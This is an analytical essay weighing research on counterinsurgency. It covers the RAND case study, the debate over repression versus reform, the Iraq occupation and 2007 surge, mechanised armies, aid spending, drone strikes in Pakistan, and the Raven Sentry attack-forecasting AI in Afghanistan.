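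The RAND study also produced a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. A government's score was the number of good practices minus the number of bad ones in the decisive phase. Every government with a positive score won, and every one with a negative score lost.

This perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew who had won when they coded the cases, and they chose 26 items from a very large set of factors. Some of the "practices" are also partly results of winning. For example, a government gets a point if it expanded the areas it had secured and another if people there felt safe. The scorecard describes what winning looks like well, but it would probably be less accurate at predicting the outcome of the next war.

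### Does repression work?

The RAND researchers tested 24 ideas about counterinsurgency and found strong evidence against only one, which they called "crush them". It meant combining collective punishment with escalating repression. Of the 33 governments that did this, 23 lost. If all 33 were among the 59 main cases, the figures for the other governments follow by subtraction:

| Government's approach | Won | Lost | Share won |
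|---|---|---|---|
| Collective punishment and escalating repression | 10 | 23 | 30% |
| One of these or neither | 18 | 8 | 69% |

A second comparison gave a similar result. Forty-four governments concentrated on destroying the insurgents, and 32 per cent of them won. Fifteen gave at least equal attention to the grievances behind the insurgency, and 73 per cent of them won. (These rates add up to only 25 wins, perhaps because some wars had mixed outcomes.)

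The second comparison shows why a list of victories is misleading. Three times as many governments concentrated on force as on grievances, so force accounts for more of the wins (about 14, compared with 11) even though it succeeded less often.

Even so, the figures don't prove that repression causes defeat. A government that is already losing may become more brutal out of desperation, and corrupt governments with undisciplined armies may be both more brutal and more likely to lose. In an earlier analysis of 30 of the wars, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) found that governments that used repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the whole war. Desperation is harder to accept as the explanation here, because winning a phase means that many of these governments were repressive while they were ahead.

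Hazelton (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bullets Not Ballots*. She reexamined five campaigns often held up as models of good governance, including Malaya, and argued that reform had little to do with the results. In the 2017 article, she gave three requirements for success. The government must buy the cooperation of rival elites, such as warlords, traditional rulers and defectors from the insurgency. It must control civilians by force so that they cannot supply the insurgents. And it must attack the insurgents until they are unable or unwilling to continue.

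Hazelton distinguished these deals, which she called accommodations, from reforms. An accommodation might be a government post for one leader, or permission for a militia to keep its criminal income. A reform, such as free elections or land redistribution, benefits the public but takes power or wealth from the people who would have to approve it, so they usually block it. Elites are also more useful to the government than ordinary villagers, because they may bring their own fighters and know about the rivalries inside an insurgency.

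Her evidence from Dhofar fits this well. British officers led the sultan's forces against a rebellion in this poor region of Oman from 1965 to 1975. The army fenced in the regional capital, burned crops and built a mined barrier 35 miles long to stop supplies. An amnesty brought former rebels into government militias, which knew the country and the people. British officials pressed for political reforms throughout and were close to despair about the reforms in 1974, though the rebels had already lost two-thirds of their strength by then.

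Malaya fits less well. Hazelton argued that force had ended the communist threat by 1949, before the government offered the resettled villagers much. Yet by her own figures there were still 507 incidents a month in 1951, and guerrillas killed the British high commissioner that October. In *Response to Article Review 87*, the US Army War College researcher Michael Fitzsimmons (2018) called both her date and her claim that the government made no reforms inaccurate. He thought the success in Malaya had too many causes to credit any one of them. They included population control, social programmes, a political settlement between ethnic groups, the commitment to independence and a boom in tin and rubber exports during the Korean War.

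The British promise of independence could have weakened the insurgency even though, as Hazelton rightly argues, the British did not make it in order to defeat the communists. Her argument about the timing of services is stronger. The authorities began systematically providing services to selected communities only in 1952, after the communists had retreated, so services cannot have caused the retreat.

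A more serious weakness is that she studies only successes. To show that coercion produces victory, she would need to show that governments that lost used less of it. South Vietnam and its American ally drove huge numbers of civilians from their homes and still lost. Her theory also excludes ethnic wars, so it does not strictly cover Sri Lanka or Chechnya, although she cites Chechnya as a war that a government won without reform or restraint.

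### The case for better government

The opposing view is that bad government causes insurgencies, so better government should end them. People with fair courts, land and some say in politics have less reason to rebel and more reason to inform on those who do. The US Army and Marine Corps adopted much of this view in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which warned that killing civilians would create new enemies.

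Some of the best evidence comes from South Vietnam, where the government passed the "Land to the Tiller" law in 1970. It gave tenant farmers the land they worked, even if they had sympathised with the Viet Cong, and compensated the owners. Fitzsimmons cites a 1972 survey that called the programme "a splendid means to pacification", though the American aid agency, which had an interest in the answer, paid for the survey. But a former communist official told the political scientist Jeffrey Race in 1970 that the land reform proposals were one of three changes that had made it much harder for the movement to find food, information and recruits.

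Race's interviews also help explain why so many aid projects disappoint. Villagers who disliked the government were glad to have its roads, loans and clinics, but they went on helping the Viet Cong because they wanted land and status redistributed, and the aid would leave the same people at the bottom of society. If these villagers were typical, reform can win support, but mainly the kind that Hazelton says ruling elites refuse to make.

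Bennett (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, notes that civil war researchers have reached no firm consensus on whether repression works. Hazelton and critics of Hazelton's work are also partly arguing about different things. The critics point out that traditional counterinsurgency theory never relied on reform alone, and the RAND study found that the more reform-minded winners also fought the insurgents and cut their supplies. Physical control of the population's food and movements looks close to essential when insurgents live off the population. The evidence that massacres and collective punishment add anything is much weaker. Control through resettlement camps is inevitably harsh, though surveillance might now provide some control without moving anyone. In the RAND data, reforms were associated with shorter wars and longer peace afterwards, so they may matter most for making a victory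 last.

### What a foreign intervener lacks

The three victories had some important conditions in common.

| War | Why the winner would stay | Insurgents' sanctuary | What the winner needed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya | Local leaders were about to inherit the state | Deep jungle, and later the Thai border | Support from Malays, obedience from the Chinese villages |
| Chechnya | Moscow considered it part of Russia, and the Kadyrovs had nowhere else to rule | Mountains and, for a time, a gorge in Georgia | Obedience |
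| Sri Lanka | The government was defending its own territory | Southern India in the 1980s, but none by 2009 | The end of the Tigers' army, then obedience |

Malaya is the partial exception, because Britain was a foreign power and needed the consent of the Malay majority, which it got by agreeing to leave. The guerrillas drew support from only part of a minority, so Britain could treat that minority harshly without losing the support of the rest of the country. Sri Lanka and Russia could do the same to Tamils and Chechens. An intervening power cannot do this when its enemy draws support from a majority, or from people in every district.

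A foreign intervener most obviously lacks the first condition, a reason to stay. Russia still subsidises Chechnya heavily. An endless expense of this kind eventually exhausts an intervener, but Moscow keeps paying because losing Chechnya would mean losing part of Russia. The intervener can try to rely on its host's commitment instead, but in the RAND study no outside power won on behalf of an uncommitted government, and the insurgents won all 17 wars in which commitment was missing. The researchers advised interveners, "You can't want it more than they do!" India's experience in Sri Lanka is an extreme example.

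Foreign intervention can succeed. Christopher Paul, who led the RAND research, reported in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013) that governments won 14 of the 28 wars in which a major power sent forces to help them, about the same rate as governments that fought alone. Governments helped by large ground forces did roughly as well as those helped by advisers and air power. But when insurgents had foreign professional troops on their side and the government had no foreign troops, as in South Vietnam in 1975, the government never won.

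The median victory took 11 years, compared with about eight for a defeat. Governments typically needed almost six more years to win after their good practices first clearly outnumbered their bad ones. A government fighting for its own country can usually wait that long, but a foreign intervener may have several elections in that time.

Whether insurgents have sanctuary depends on geography and on what the intervener is willing to do to neighbouring countries. The Malayan peninsula was easy to isolate, while closing the Ho Chi Minh Trail would have meant a larger war in Laos. The third condition depends on the intervener's aim. In Sullivan's terms, Sri Lanka's aim was largely a brute-force one, because the government wanted territory back and had its own officials to run it. An intervener that wants to withdraw needs a host government that people will obey after the foreign troops have left.

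A democracy that intervened in such a war would also find these methods hard to copy. In December 1948 British soldiers shot 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali in Malaya, and during the emergency the colonial government held 34,000 people without trial for more than 28 days, according to *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, Hazelton's Belfer Center summary of her research. The Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols now forbid attacks on civilians and collective punishment, and they restrict forced resettlement. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia in more than 200 cases from Chechnya, though Russia has prosecuted very few of those responsible. Hazelton does not recommend such methods. She thinks Western governments should decide before they intervene whether keeping a client in power is worth what it would take.

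## Iraq, 2003 to 2017: a fast victory, an insurgency and the surge

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. The Iraqi army was larger than the invading force, but American aircraft wrecked many of its units from a distance, and most of its soldiers went home. Fewer than 150 Americans had died by 1 May, when President Bush announced the end of major combat. Removing Saddam Hussein's regime was a brute-force aim, and the coalition achieved it quickly and with few losses.

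The coalition then had to run a country of about 25 million people, most of them Shia Arabs. Sunni Arabs, perhaps a fifth of the population, had held most of the senior posts under Saddam and had the most to lose.

### The occupation's first decisions

In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, publicly rejected the figure. When Baghdad fell, the troops there could not stop looters from stripping most of the ministries, and people carried off weapons and explosives from unguarded army depots across the country. American troop strength then averaged 135,000 to 140,000 until early 2007 (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, *Testing the Surge*, 2012).

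In May, Paul Bremer took over the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government. His first order barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath party from public jobs and removed lower-ranking full members from senior posts in ministries, hospitals and universities. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from 20,000 to 100,000. They included thousands of teachers, many of whom had joined the party to get promoted. Bremer later said he had been wrong to let Iraqi politicians carry out the order, because they applied it much more widely than he intended.

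Bremer's second order dissolved the army and put roughly 400,000 men out of work. He argued that the army had already dissolved itself, since the soldiers had gone home and looters had wrecked the barracks, and that many Shia and Kurds would have seen a recalled army as the return of Saddam's. This is a fair argument against recalling whole divisions at once, but it does not explain why the authority left armed and trained men without pay. It began paying them stipends only after weeks of protests.

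The occupation also organised politics by sect. Bremer's advisory council had fixed shares for Shia, Sunnis and Kurds. Most Sunni Arabs boycotted the first election in January 2005, and Shia parties won control of the Interior Ministry. Militiamen in the ministry's police units kidnapped and murdered Sunnis. In February 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni jihadist group, bombed a Shia shrine in Samarra. Shia militias took revenge on Sunni neighbourhoods, and by August more than 1,500 civilians were dying each month.

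Some Sunni resistance was probably unavoidable, since a foreign army had just ended Sunni dominance. The occupation's decisions made it much stronger by supplying it with experienced officers and explosives and by giving Sunnis a reason to distrust the new state. The occupation also had too few troops, despite advice to send more.

### Mechanised armies and lost information

American soldiers could win almost any firefight in Iraq but often did not know who had attacked them. Lyall and Wilson (2009) traced this problem to the way modern armies move and feed themselves in *Rage Against the Machines*. Until the First World War, armies took most of their food and fodder from the country where they fought. Soldiers dealt with local people constantly, and often brutally, so they learned about local feuds and who might collaborate. A mechanised army brings its supplies from home, needs many of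 its soldiers to drive and repair vehicles, and tends to live on large bases. It therefore has less contact with civilians, which makes it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else.

Lyall and Wilson compiled data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of the wars before the First World War and 40 per cent of the later ones. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. Arreguín-Toft found a similar decline. However, many things besides armies' use of vehicles changed after 1918, including how widely nationalism had spread.

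A better test compares armies within the later period. Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four levels of mechanisation. They estimated that the most mechanised armies were half as likely to win as the least mechanised, although the margin of error for that reduction ran from 7 to 89 per cent. Mechanisation still mattered when they allowed for differences between decades. Foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. Substantial outside support for the insurgents reduced the government's chances by 87 per cent. Mountains made no measurable difference.

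They also found that states using more than 25 helicopters won only 4 of 32 wars since 1945, while other states won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence, because governments may send helicopters to the wars they find hardest to win.

To see whether information was the cause, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and early 2004. The 101st Airborne was mostly light infantry, and the 4th Infantry was the most heavily mechanised division in the Army.

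| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Iraqis in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks a day | About 5 | The most of any division |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry covers a task force of 35,000 that included the division, so the real gap was wider. The 101st received no tips from local people in May 2003, but it was getting about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January, and it used them to raid particular houses. The 4th Infantry arrested nearly 10,000 people during its tour, and Army inspectors concluded that it was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. Half of the town of Sharqat lay in each division's area.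 Its mayor repeatedly asked the Americans to put the whole town under the 101st, but the occupation authority refused.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The 4th Infantry's area included Tikrit, Saddam's home region, while the 101st's included many Kurds, who mostly welcomed the Americans. The 101st's commander, David Petraeus, took an unusual interest in counterinsurgency. Wilson had been the division's chief of plans. The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th Infantry's 96, so by that measure it was the more mechanised division. Lyall and Wilson called the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

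Later research has complicated the argument. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between how mechanised a force was and how many civilians it killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. If mechanised armies were much worse at identifying insurgents, they would probably kill more civilians by mistake. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes two studies that used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare different kinds of force. They suggest that both a unit's equipment and how commanders use the unit matter. The 101st fits this view, since Petraeus could have kept his infantry on their bases.

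Patrolling on foot was also more dangerous, and the 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th Infantry. According to Caverley, a democracy will usually prefer the armour. What the division learned did not last either. Officers noticed that Iraqis gave fewer tips towards the end of a unit's tour, because they did not yet trust its replacement. A much smaller force took over Mosul, the main city in the 101st's area, in early 2004. That November insurgents overran the city's police stations and most of the police deserted.

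### When civilians inform

If information from civilians is so important, the way each side treats them should affect the number of attacks. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this with weekly data for Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. They combined about 169,000 military reports of insurgent attacks with records of civilian deaths that the organisation Iraq Body Count compiled from news reports, hospitals and morgues.

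Districts with many attacks usually have many civilian deaths too, so a simple correlation would show little about whether the deaths affect later attacks. Condra and Shapiro relied on the chance involved in who dies in a firefight, such as whether a stray bullet hits a wall or a person. The number of attacks in a district was very similar from one week to the next (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians that coalition forces killed was almost unpredictable (0.04). The researchers then looked at how attacks changed in the week after coalition forces killed civilians.

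Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The changes were in shootings and roadside bombings, which a neighbour's warning can easily prevent, but not in rocket and mortar fire, which insurgents can launch from far away. One would expect this pattern if civilians' anger over the killings affected whether they informed on insurgents.

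The article's two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain. One method matched district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence. It implied that a typical coalition incident, with two civilian deaths, led to 0.9 extra attacks in an average district the following week. The other method compared week-to-week changes and implied one extra attack for every 67 such incidents, an effect about sixty times smaller. For insurgent killings, the article reports 3.6 fewer attacks after an average incident in a mixed district, but its own table implies a reduction of about 0.4, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

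Condra and Shapiro had no data on tips from civilians, but Shapiro and Andrew Shaver later obtained declassified counts of the tips Iraqis gave coalition forces. They found that tips declined after coalition forces killed civilians and increased after insurgents did, a result that *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Foreign Affairs, 2017) presented to a wider audience. This is the most direct evidence that civilians gave or withheld information to punish whichever side had harmed them.

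Commanders also tried to gain information by providing aid. The United States spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction in Iraq by the end of 2007. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) examines $2.9 billion in spending, most of it from a fund that officers used for local projects such as wells and school repairs. Officers spent more in violent districts, which made the money appear to increase violence. Berman and his co-authors therefore compared changes in spending with changes in violence within each district, over half-year periods from 2004 to 2008.

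Before 2007 the money had no detectable effect. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months, compared with an average of 58.6 for the whole period. The most useful projects probably came first and later ones would have achieved less, so these figures don't imply that $37 per resident would have ended the violence. Projects costing $50,000 or less reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones, perhaps because local officers could choose them without approval from distant superiors. Other reconstruction spending, which was about six times as large, did not reduce violence.

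The results were much the same without Baghdad, where most of the reinforcements went, which suggests that the arrival of more troops does not alone explain the improvement after 2006. In follow-up work, Berman, Felter and Shapiro found that aid reduced violence more where projects were small, troops were numerous and development experts were available. Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that the same fund had no discernible effect in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009. Aid seems to have helped mainly when soldiers could protect the people who accepted it.

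### Why violence fell in 2007

In January 2007 Bush announced the "surge", which would send about 30,000 more troops to Iraq under Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of large bases into small outposts in threatened neighbourhoods, had them patrol on foot, and made protecting civilians their main job. Between May and December 2007, American deaths fell from 126 a month to 23, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. Civilian deaths later averaged about 200 a month.

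Many people in Washington credited the surge with the fall in killing, but two other explanations were also popular. One was that Shia militias had finished driving Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods. As the journalist Patrick Cockburn put it, "the killing stopped because there was no one left to kill." The other was the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The Americans paid these men $300 a month as "Sons of Iraq", and by the end of 2007 there were 100,000 of them.

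Biddle and colleagues tested these explanations with 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. They found that sectarian separation did not fit where the violence took place or when it subsided. Much of it took place in Anbar, a province that was almost entirely Sunni and so had no mixed population to separate. In Baghdad, Sadr's Mahdi Army, the largest Shia militia, used the mixed districts it had cleared as bases for attacking adjacent Sunni districts. By mid-2007 it had taken perhaps half of a Sunni area in central Baghdad that had held more than 1.5 million people, which left many potential targets when the killing subsided.

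The Awakening could not have succeeded alone, because Sunni groups had tried and failed to change sides at least four times between 2004 and 2006. In November 2005, for example, 17 tribal elders in Anbar broke with al-Qaeda and sent their men to join the police. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a recruitment drive, killing 70 people. By the end of the month it had murdered almost half the elders, and the movement collapsed. The movement that survived began in Ramadi in the autumn of 2006, where an American colonel, Sean MacFarland, was already using methods like those Petraeus later adopted and could protect the tribesmen.

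Biddle and colleagues tested whether the surge would have worked without the Sons of Iraq by studying 38 areas where they knew when the first Sons of Iraq started work. They measured each month's attacks as a percentage of that area's worst month, then fitted one straight line to the three months before the start date and another to the three months after. If the surge alone was enough, violence should already have been falling fast before the start date.

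In 24 of the 38 areas, violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. The average rate of decline rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points a month. The researchers estimated that at the earlier pace, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops went home in July 2008. The evidence clearly favoured the surge alone as the explanation in only three areas. In part of Diyala province, 25,000 American and about 50,000 Iraqi troops reduced violence without the Sons of Iraq, but the coalition could not have concentrated forces like that across the country.

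Biddle and colleagues concluded that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other. American troops protected the Sunnis who changed sides, who then told them who the remaining insurgents were and where they had hidden their bombs. As the Sunni threat receded and more American troops became free to fight the Mahdi Army, Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007. The researchers could not separate the effect of extra troops from that of new tactics. But the surge, including new Iraqi units, increased total forces by less than 15 per cent, so the tactics may well have mattered more.

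The sociologists Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, objected that every area in the sample had Sons of Iraq, and that only one was a Baghdad neighbourhood east of the Tigris, where Sadr was strongest. They also thought the straight lines were misleading. In eight of the 24 supporting areas, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq started and did not drop suddenly afterwards. Without those eight, only 42 per cent of the areas support the theory.

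They gave more credit to Sadr's ceasefire. Iraq Body Count's monthly total of civilian deaths fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September, the largest drop in the period. These figures exaggerate the ceasefire's effect, because August's total includes several hundred Yazidis killed in a single al-Qaeda truck bomb attack. In a poll taken a week before the ceasefire, 61 per cent of Iraqis said security in the country had got worse over the previous six months. By March 2008 only 26 per cent said so. Sadr may also have called the ceasefire because of the surge and the Awakening, which would make it part of their effect.

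Minkov and Tikuisis argue in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If so, it had not fallen far. In the 38 areas, attacks still averaged 97 per cent of their late-2006 level when the Sons of Iraq started, and they were still rising in half of the areas.

The combined explanation is the best of these, although the critics are right that the evidence from the 38 areas supports it less strongly than the headline figure suggests. It also implies limits on how far other armies can copy the surge. Better intelligence might have found more of al-Qaeda's bomb-makers, but the Awakening also took most of the Sunni insurgency out of the fight, and the insurgents agreed to that for their own reasons. They resented al-Qaeda's brutality and its seizure of their smuggling income, and they were losing Baghdad to the Shia militias.

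### Maliki's government and the fall of Mosul

The Sons of Iraq had made their deal with American officers, not the Iraqi government, and many of their leaders asked the Americans to keep Iraqi troops out of their areas. A Belfer Center brief on the surge research warned against assuming that the Americans had won hearts and minds in 2007, because the main American contribution was the firepower that protected Sunnis who changed sides. The fall in violence gave Iraq's leaders time to reach a political settlement but did not make them want one.

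Nouri al-Maliki, the Shia prime minister from 2006, distrusted the Sons of Iraq as former insurgents. His government promised jobs in the security forces to about a fifth of them and civilian work to the rest, but was slow to deliver either. In the 2010 election his list won two fewer seats than a rival list that most Sunnis supported, but he stayed in office by making a deal with the other Shia parties. The last American troops left in December 2011, under an agreement that Bush had signed in 2008. Within days Maliki's government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president. In April 2013 security forces killed dozens of people at a Sunni protest camp in Hawija.

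Maliki also chose army commanders for their loyalty. Some sold posts or collected the pay of soldiers who did not exist. An American commission had reported in 2007 that poor leadership, discipline and supply limited the army, and that the national police were too sectarian to be viable. The United States spent more than $20 billion on Iraq's forces, but it could not make Maliki promote the best officers.

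Al-Qaeda in Iraq had meanwhile recovered, expanded into the civil war in Syria and renamed itself Islamic State. In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 of its fighters attacked Mosul, a mostly Sunni city defended on paper by tens of thousands of soldiers and police. The senior commanders fled, their men abandoned American-made vehicles and weapons, and the city fell on 10 June. Four army divisions disintegrated within days. The soldiers had far better equipment than their attackers, but the government lacked what RAND calls commitment. Few soldiers were willing to die for their commanders or for Maliki's government, and many people in Mosul saw the soldiers as hostile.

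Some American officers and politicians blamed the American withdrawal. Had a few thousand troops stayed, they might have noticed the Iraqi army's decay, and American aircraft could have struck the columns advancing on Mosul. But Maliki had already sidelined Sunni rivals while tens of thousands of American troops were in the country, so a smaller force probably would not have made him govern differently.

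Maliki lost office that August, and the United States began bombing Islamic State. Around 5,000 American troops eventually returned, mainly as advisers. Iraqi soldiers, Kurdish forces and Shia militias did most of the ground fighting. Islamic State was trying to govern cities, so it had to defend them, which made it an easier target than the insurgents of 2006. Even so, the battle to retake Mosul lasted from October 2016 to July 2017, ruined much of the city and killed thousands of civilians. The Iraqi government declared victory in December 2017, though Islamic State cells continued to carry out bombings and assassinations.

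The war also strengthened Iran. Iran had sheltered several of the Shia parties that came to power after 2003, and it had armed militias that killed American soldiers. In 2014, when the regular army had collapsed, Iranian officers helped organise Shia volunteers against Islamic State. Two years later Iraq's parliament made these militias an official part of the armed forces, so the state was paying men whose commanders often looked to Tehran for guidance.

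### Results against aims

American aims changed during the war. By 2006 Bush wanted an Iraq that could govern, sustain and defend itself. In 2014 President Barack Obama set the narrower aim of destroying Islamic State.

| Aim | Adopted | Position at the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm Iraq | 2003 | Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons to give up |
| End Iraq's support for terrorism | 2003 | Saddam was gone, but his fall had opened the country to al-Qaeda and then Islamic State |
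| Free the Iraqi people | 2003 | Iraqis had competitive elections, along with militias and severe corruption |
| An Iraq able to govern, sustain and defend itself | By 2006 | Failed in 2014; partly recovered with foreign help |
| Destroy Islamic State | 2014 | It had lost its territory in Iraq but survived as an insurgency |

The war was a failure when measured against its original aims. Disarming Iraq of weapons of mass destruction was unnecessary, and the invasion made terrorism worse for more than a decade. Iraqis gained a freedom to vote and speak that they had lacked under Saddam, but well over 100,000 civilians died violently in the years that followed. According to the US Army's own history of the war, published in 2019, Iran appeared to be the only victor.

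That judgement is a little too harsh. Iran has great influence in Iraq but does not control it. In 2019 Iraqi protesters, most of them Shia, burned Iranian consulates. Unlike South Vietnam, the Iraqi state survived the collapse of much of its army, and its own soldiers did most of the work of retaking the country. The United States therefore achieved part of its reduced aim, a state that could hold together with limited outside help, though Iraq was far from the ally Bush had hoped for.

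## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021: military dominance and a state that collapsed

American forces controlled the air over Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and the Taliban could rarely hold ground against them for long. In August 2021, the Afghan army failed and the state collapsed with it. The Taliban entered Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. The Iraqi state had survived a similar failure in 2014, when much of its army broke up.

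The opening campaign was even more one-sided than the invasion of Iraq. American bombing began on 7 October 2001. A few hundred CIA officers and special operations soldiers joined the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias that had been losing to the Taliban, and directed air strikes on Taliban positions. Kabul fell on 13 November, and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, fell in early December. About a dozen Americans had died by the end of the year.

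That December, Afghan factions met in Bonn, Germany, and agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai. The Taliban were not invited. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008, interviewed former officials for its last report, *Seventeen Years of Reconstruction Oversight* (2025). Douglas Lute, who coordinated the war from the White House in later years of the war, told SIGAR that excluding the Taliban "set the fuse" that burned until 2021. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador in Kabul, replied that the war had looked won in 2002, and that nobody could have been expected to treat a beaten army as a political force.

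Neumann is right that the Taliban looked finished. But some Taliban leaders reportedly asked Karzai for an amnesty when they gave up Kandahar, and Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, publicly ruled out a deal that would let the Taliban's leader live in peace. A settlement then might have failed, but the United States would have lost very little by trying.

### Night raids and biometric records

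The Taliban rebuilt in Pakistan and were fighting in large numbers again by 2006. President Obama sent reinforcements in 2009, and special operations troops began raiding houses almost every night to kill or capture specific insurgents. The American command credited these troops with killing or capturing 365 insurgent leaders and about 2,400 other fighters over three months in the summer of 2010.

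The Taliban usually replaced a lost commander within weeks, often with a younger man who had fewer ties to local elders. The night raids also angered people who had nothing to do with the Taliban, because soldiers burst into rooms where women were sleeping. Karzai spent years demanding an end to the raids, and in April 2012 the United States agreed to put Afghan forces formally in charge of them.

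Soldiers also collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. By late 2011 the coalition and the Afghan government had records on about 1.1 million Afghans, including roughly one in six men of fighting age. When 475 prisoners escaped from a Kandahar jail through a tunnel in April 2011, guards at checkpoints and border crossings used the records to recapture about 35 within days. Technicians could sometimes match a fingerprint on a bomb to a name. American patrols in Vietnam had no comparable way to tell a guerrilla from a farmer. In 2021 the Taliban captured some of the scanners and took over government databases, which endangered people who had worked with the coalition.

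### The drone campaign in Pakistan

Researchers have measured the effects of drone strikes more carefully than those of night raids, and have mainly studied strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas along the Afghan border. Beginning in 2004, the CIA carried out more than 400 strikes there against al-Qaeda, the Pakistan Taliban (a separate movement that fought the Pakistani state) and other groups.

The political scientist Asfandyar Mir, in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, argues that the drone campaign badly damaged both al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban. From 2004 to 2007 the United States had too few drones and too little intelligence, and both groups expanded. After the United States greatly increased surveillance in 2008, the groups lost bases and many of their men deserted. Surviving mid-level members told Mir that they had been short of recruits, contrary to the common view that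 civilian deaths drew in many angry volunteers.

In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Dylan Moore estimated that the programme reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by nine to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before it began, and casualties by 51 to 86 a month, from about 100. The strikes killed too few people to explain these declines. Much of the effect came from fear of being targeted, which led fighters to stop using radios and phones, avoid meetings and suspect each other of spying.

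In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) found a less encouraging effect by comparing strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that targeted one but missed. Whether a missile hits its target is largely a matter of luck, so the groups should otherwise be similar. In three of the six months after a hit, the group carried out 48 to 70 per cent more attacks than it would have after a miss. The difference in the other three months was not statistically significant. Rigterink thinks the most likely reason for the increase is that new leaders had less control over their men, since attacks on civilians and attacks that nobody claimed rose most.

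These findings are compatible. Mir and Moore measured how the whole drone programme affected violence in the area under the drones, while Rigterink measured how a group's attacks anywhere in the world changed after a strike killed its leader. Constant surveillance can make it hard for a group to operate in one area even if killing its leader makes the remaining members more violent. On this evidence, surveillance may have been more useful than killing leaders.

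According to Mir, strikes succeed only if the attacker knows the local population in detail and acts on intelligence before the target moves. In Pakistan, the CIA had secret help from Pakistani intelligence, and Pakistan's army then sent in ground troops to take control. Mir warned that strikes alone were unlikely to stabilise Afghanistan, because the government was too weak to take over territory even after its enemies had suffered heavy losses.

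Pakistan's help also did not extend to fighting the Afghan Taliban, whose leaders lived mostly around the Pakistani city of Quetta. Pakistani intelligence had supported the movement since the 1990s and wanted a friendly government in Kabul, partly to keep out Indian influence. The United States relied on roads through Pakistan to supply its troops, and Pakistan had nuclear weapons, so Washington was reluctant to attack the sanctuary directly. In May 2016 an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, as he drove through the Pakistani province of Baluchistan. Within days the Taliban named a successor, Haibatullah Akhundzada, who led them to victory five years later. American drones could reach Baluchistan, so the sanctuary was protected mainly by the consequences of a quarrel with Pakistan.

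### Raven Sentry

As the United States withdrew troops, it lost many of the patrols and informants that had warned it of attacks. In 2019 intelligence officers in Kabul began building an AI system, Raven Sentry, to make up for part of this loss. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served on the coalition's intelligence staff, described the system in 2024 in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal.

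The system used unclassified data, including weather reports, the calendar, news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. The team trained it on records of past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Insurgents had often attacked the same places at the same time of year as their predecessors, and they preferred warm, dry nights with little moonlight. Raven Sentry looked for combinations of such signs and warned analysts when a district or provincial centre was at risk, so that they could direct drones and other sensors there.

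According to Spahr, its forecasts were about 70 per cent accurate by October 2020, meaning that an attack followed about seven in ten of its most confident warnings. He judged that human analysts were about as accurate but took much longer.

That figure does not show how many attacks the system missed. Suppose insurgents attack 100 times in a month and the system gives ten confident warnings, seven of them correct. By this measure it is 70 per cent accurate, but it has missed 93 attacks. In a district that insurgents attack most weeks, even a system that always predicted an attack would often be right. Raven Sentry was still a considerable achievement for a small team using public data, and the American withdrawal in 2021 ended it before anyone could test it for long.

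A better version would have given Afghan garrisons more time to prepare for an assault, but it would have been less able to help in the summer of 2021, when many garrisons surrendered without being assaulted.

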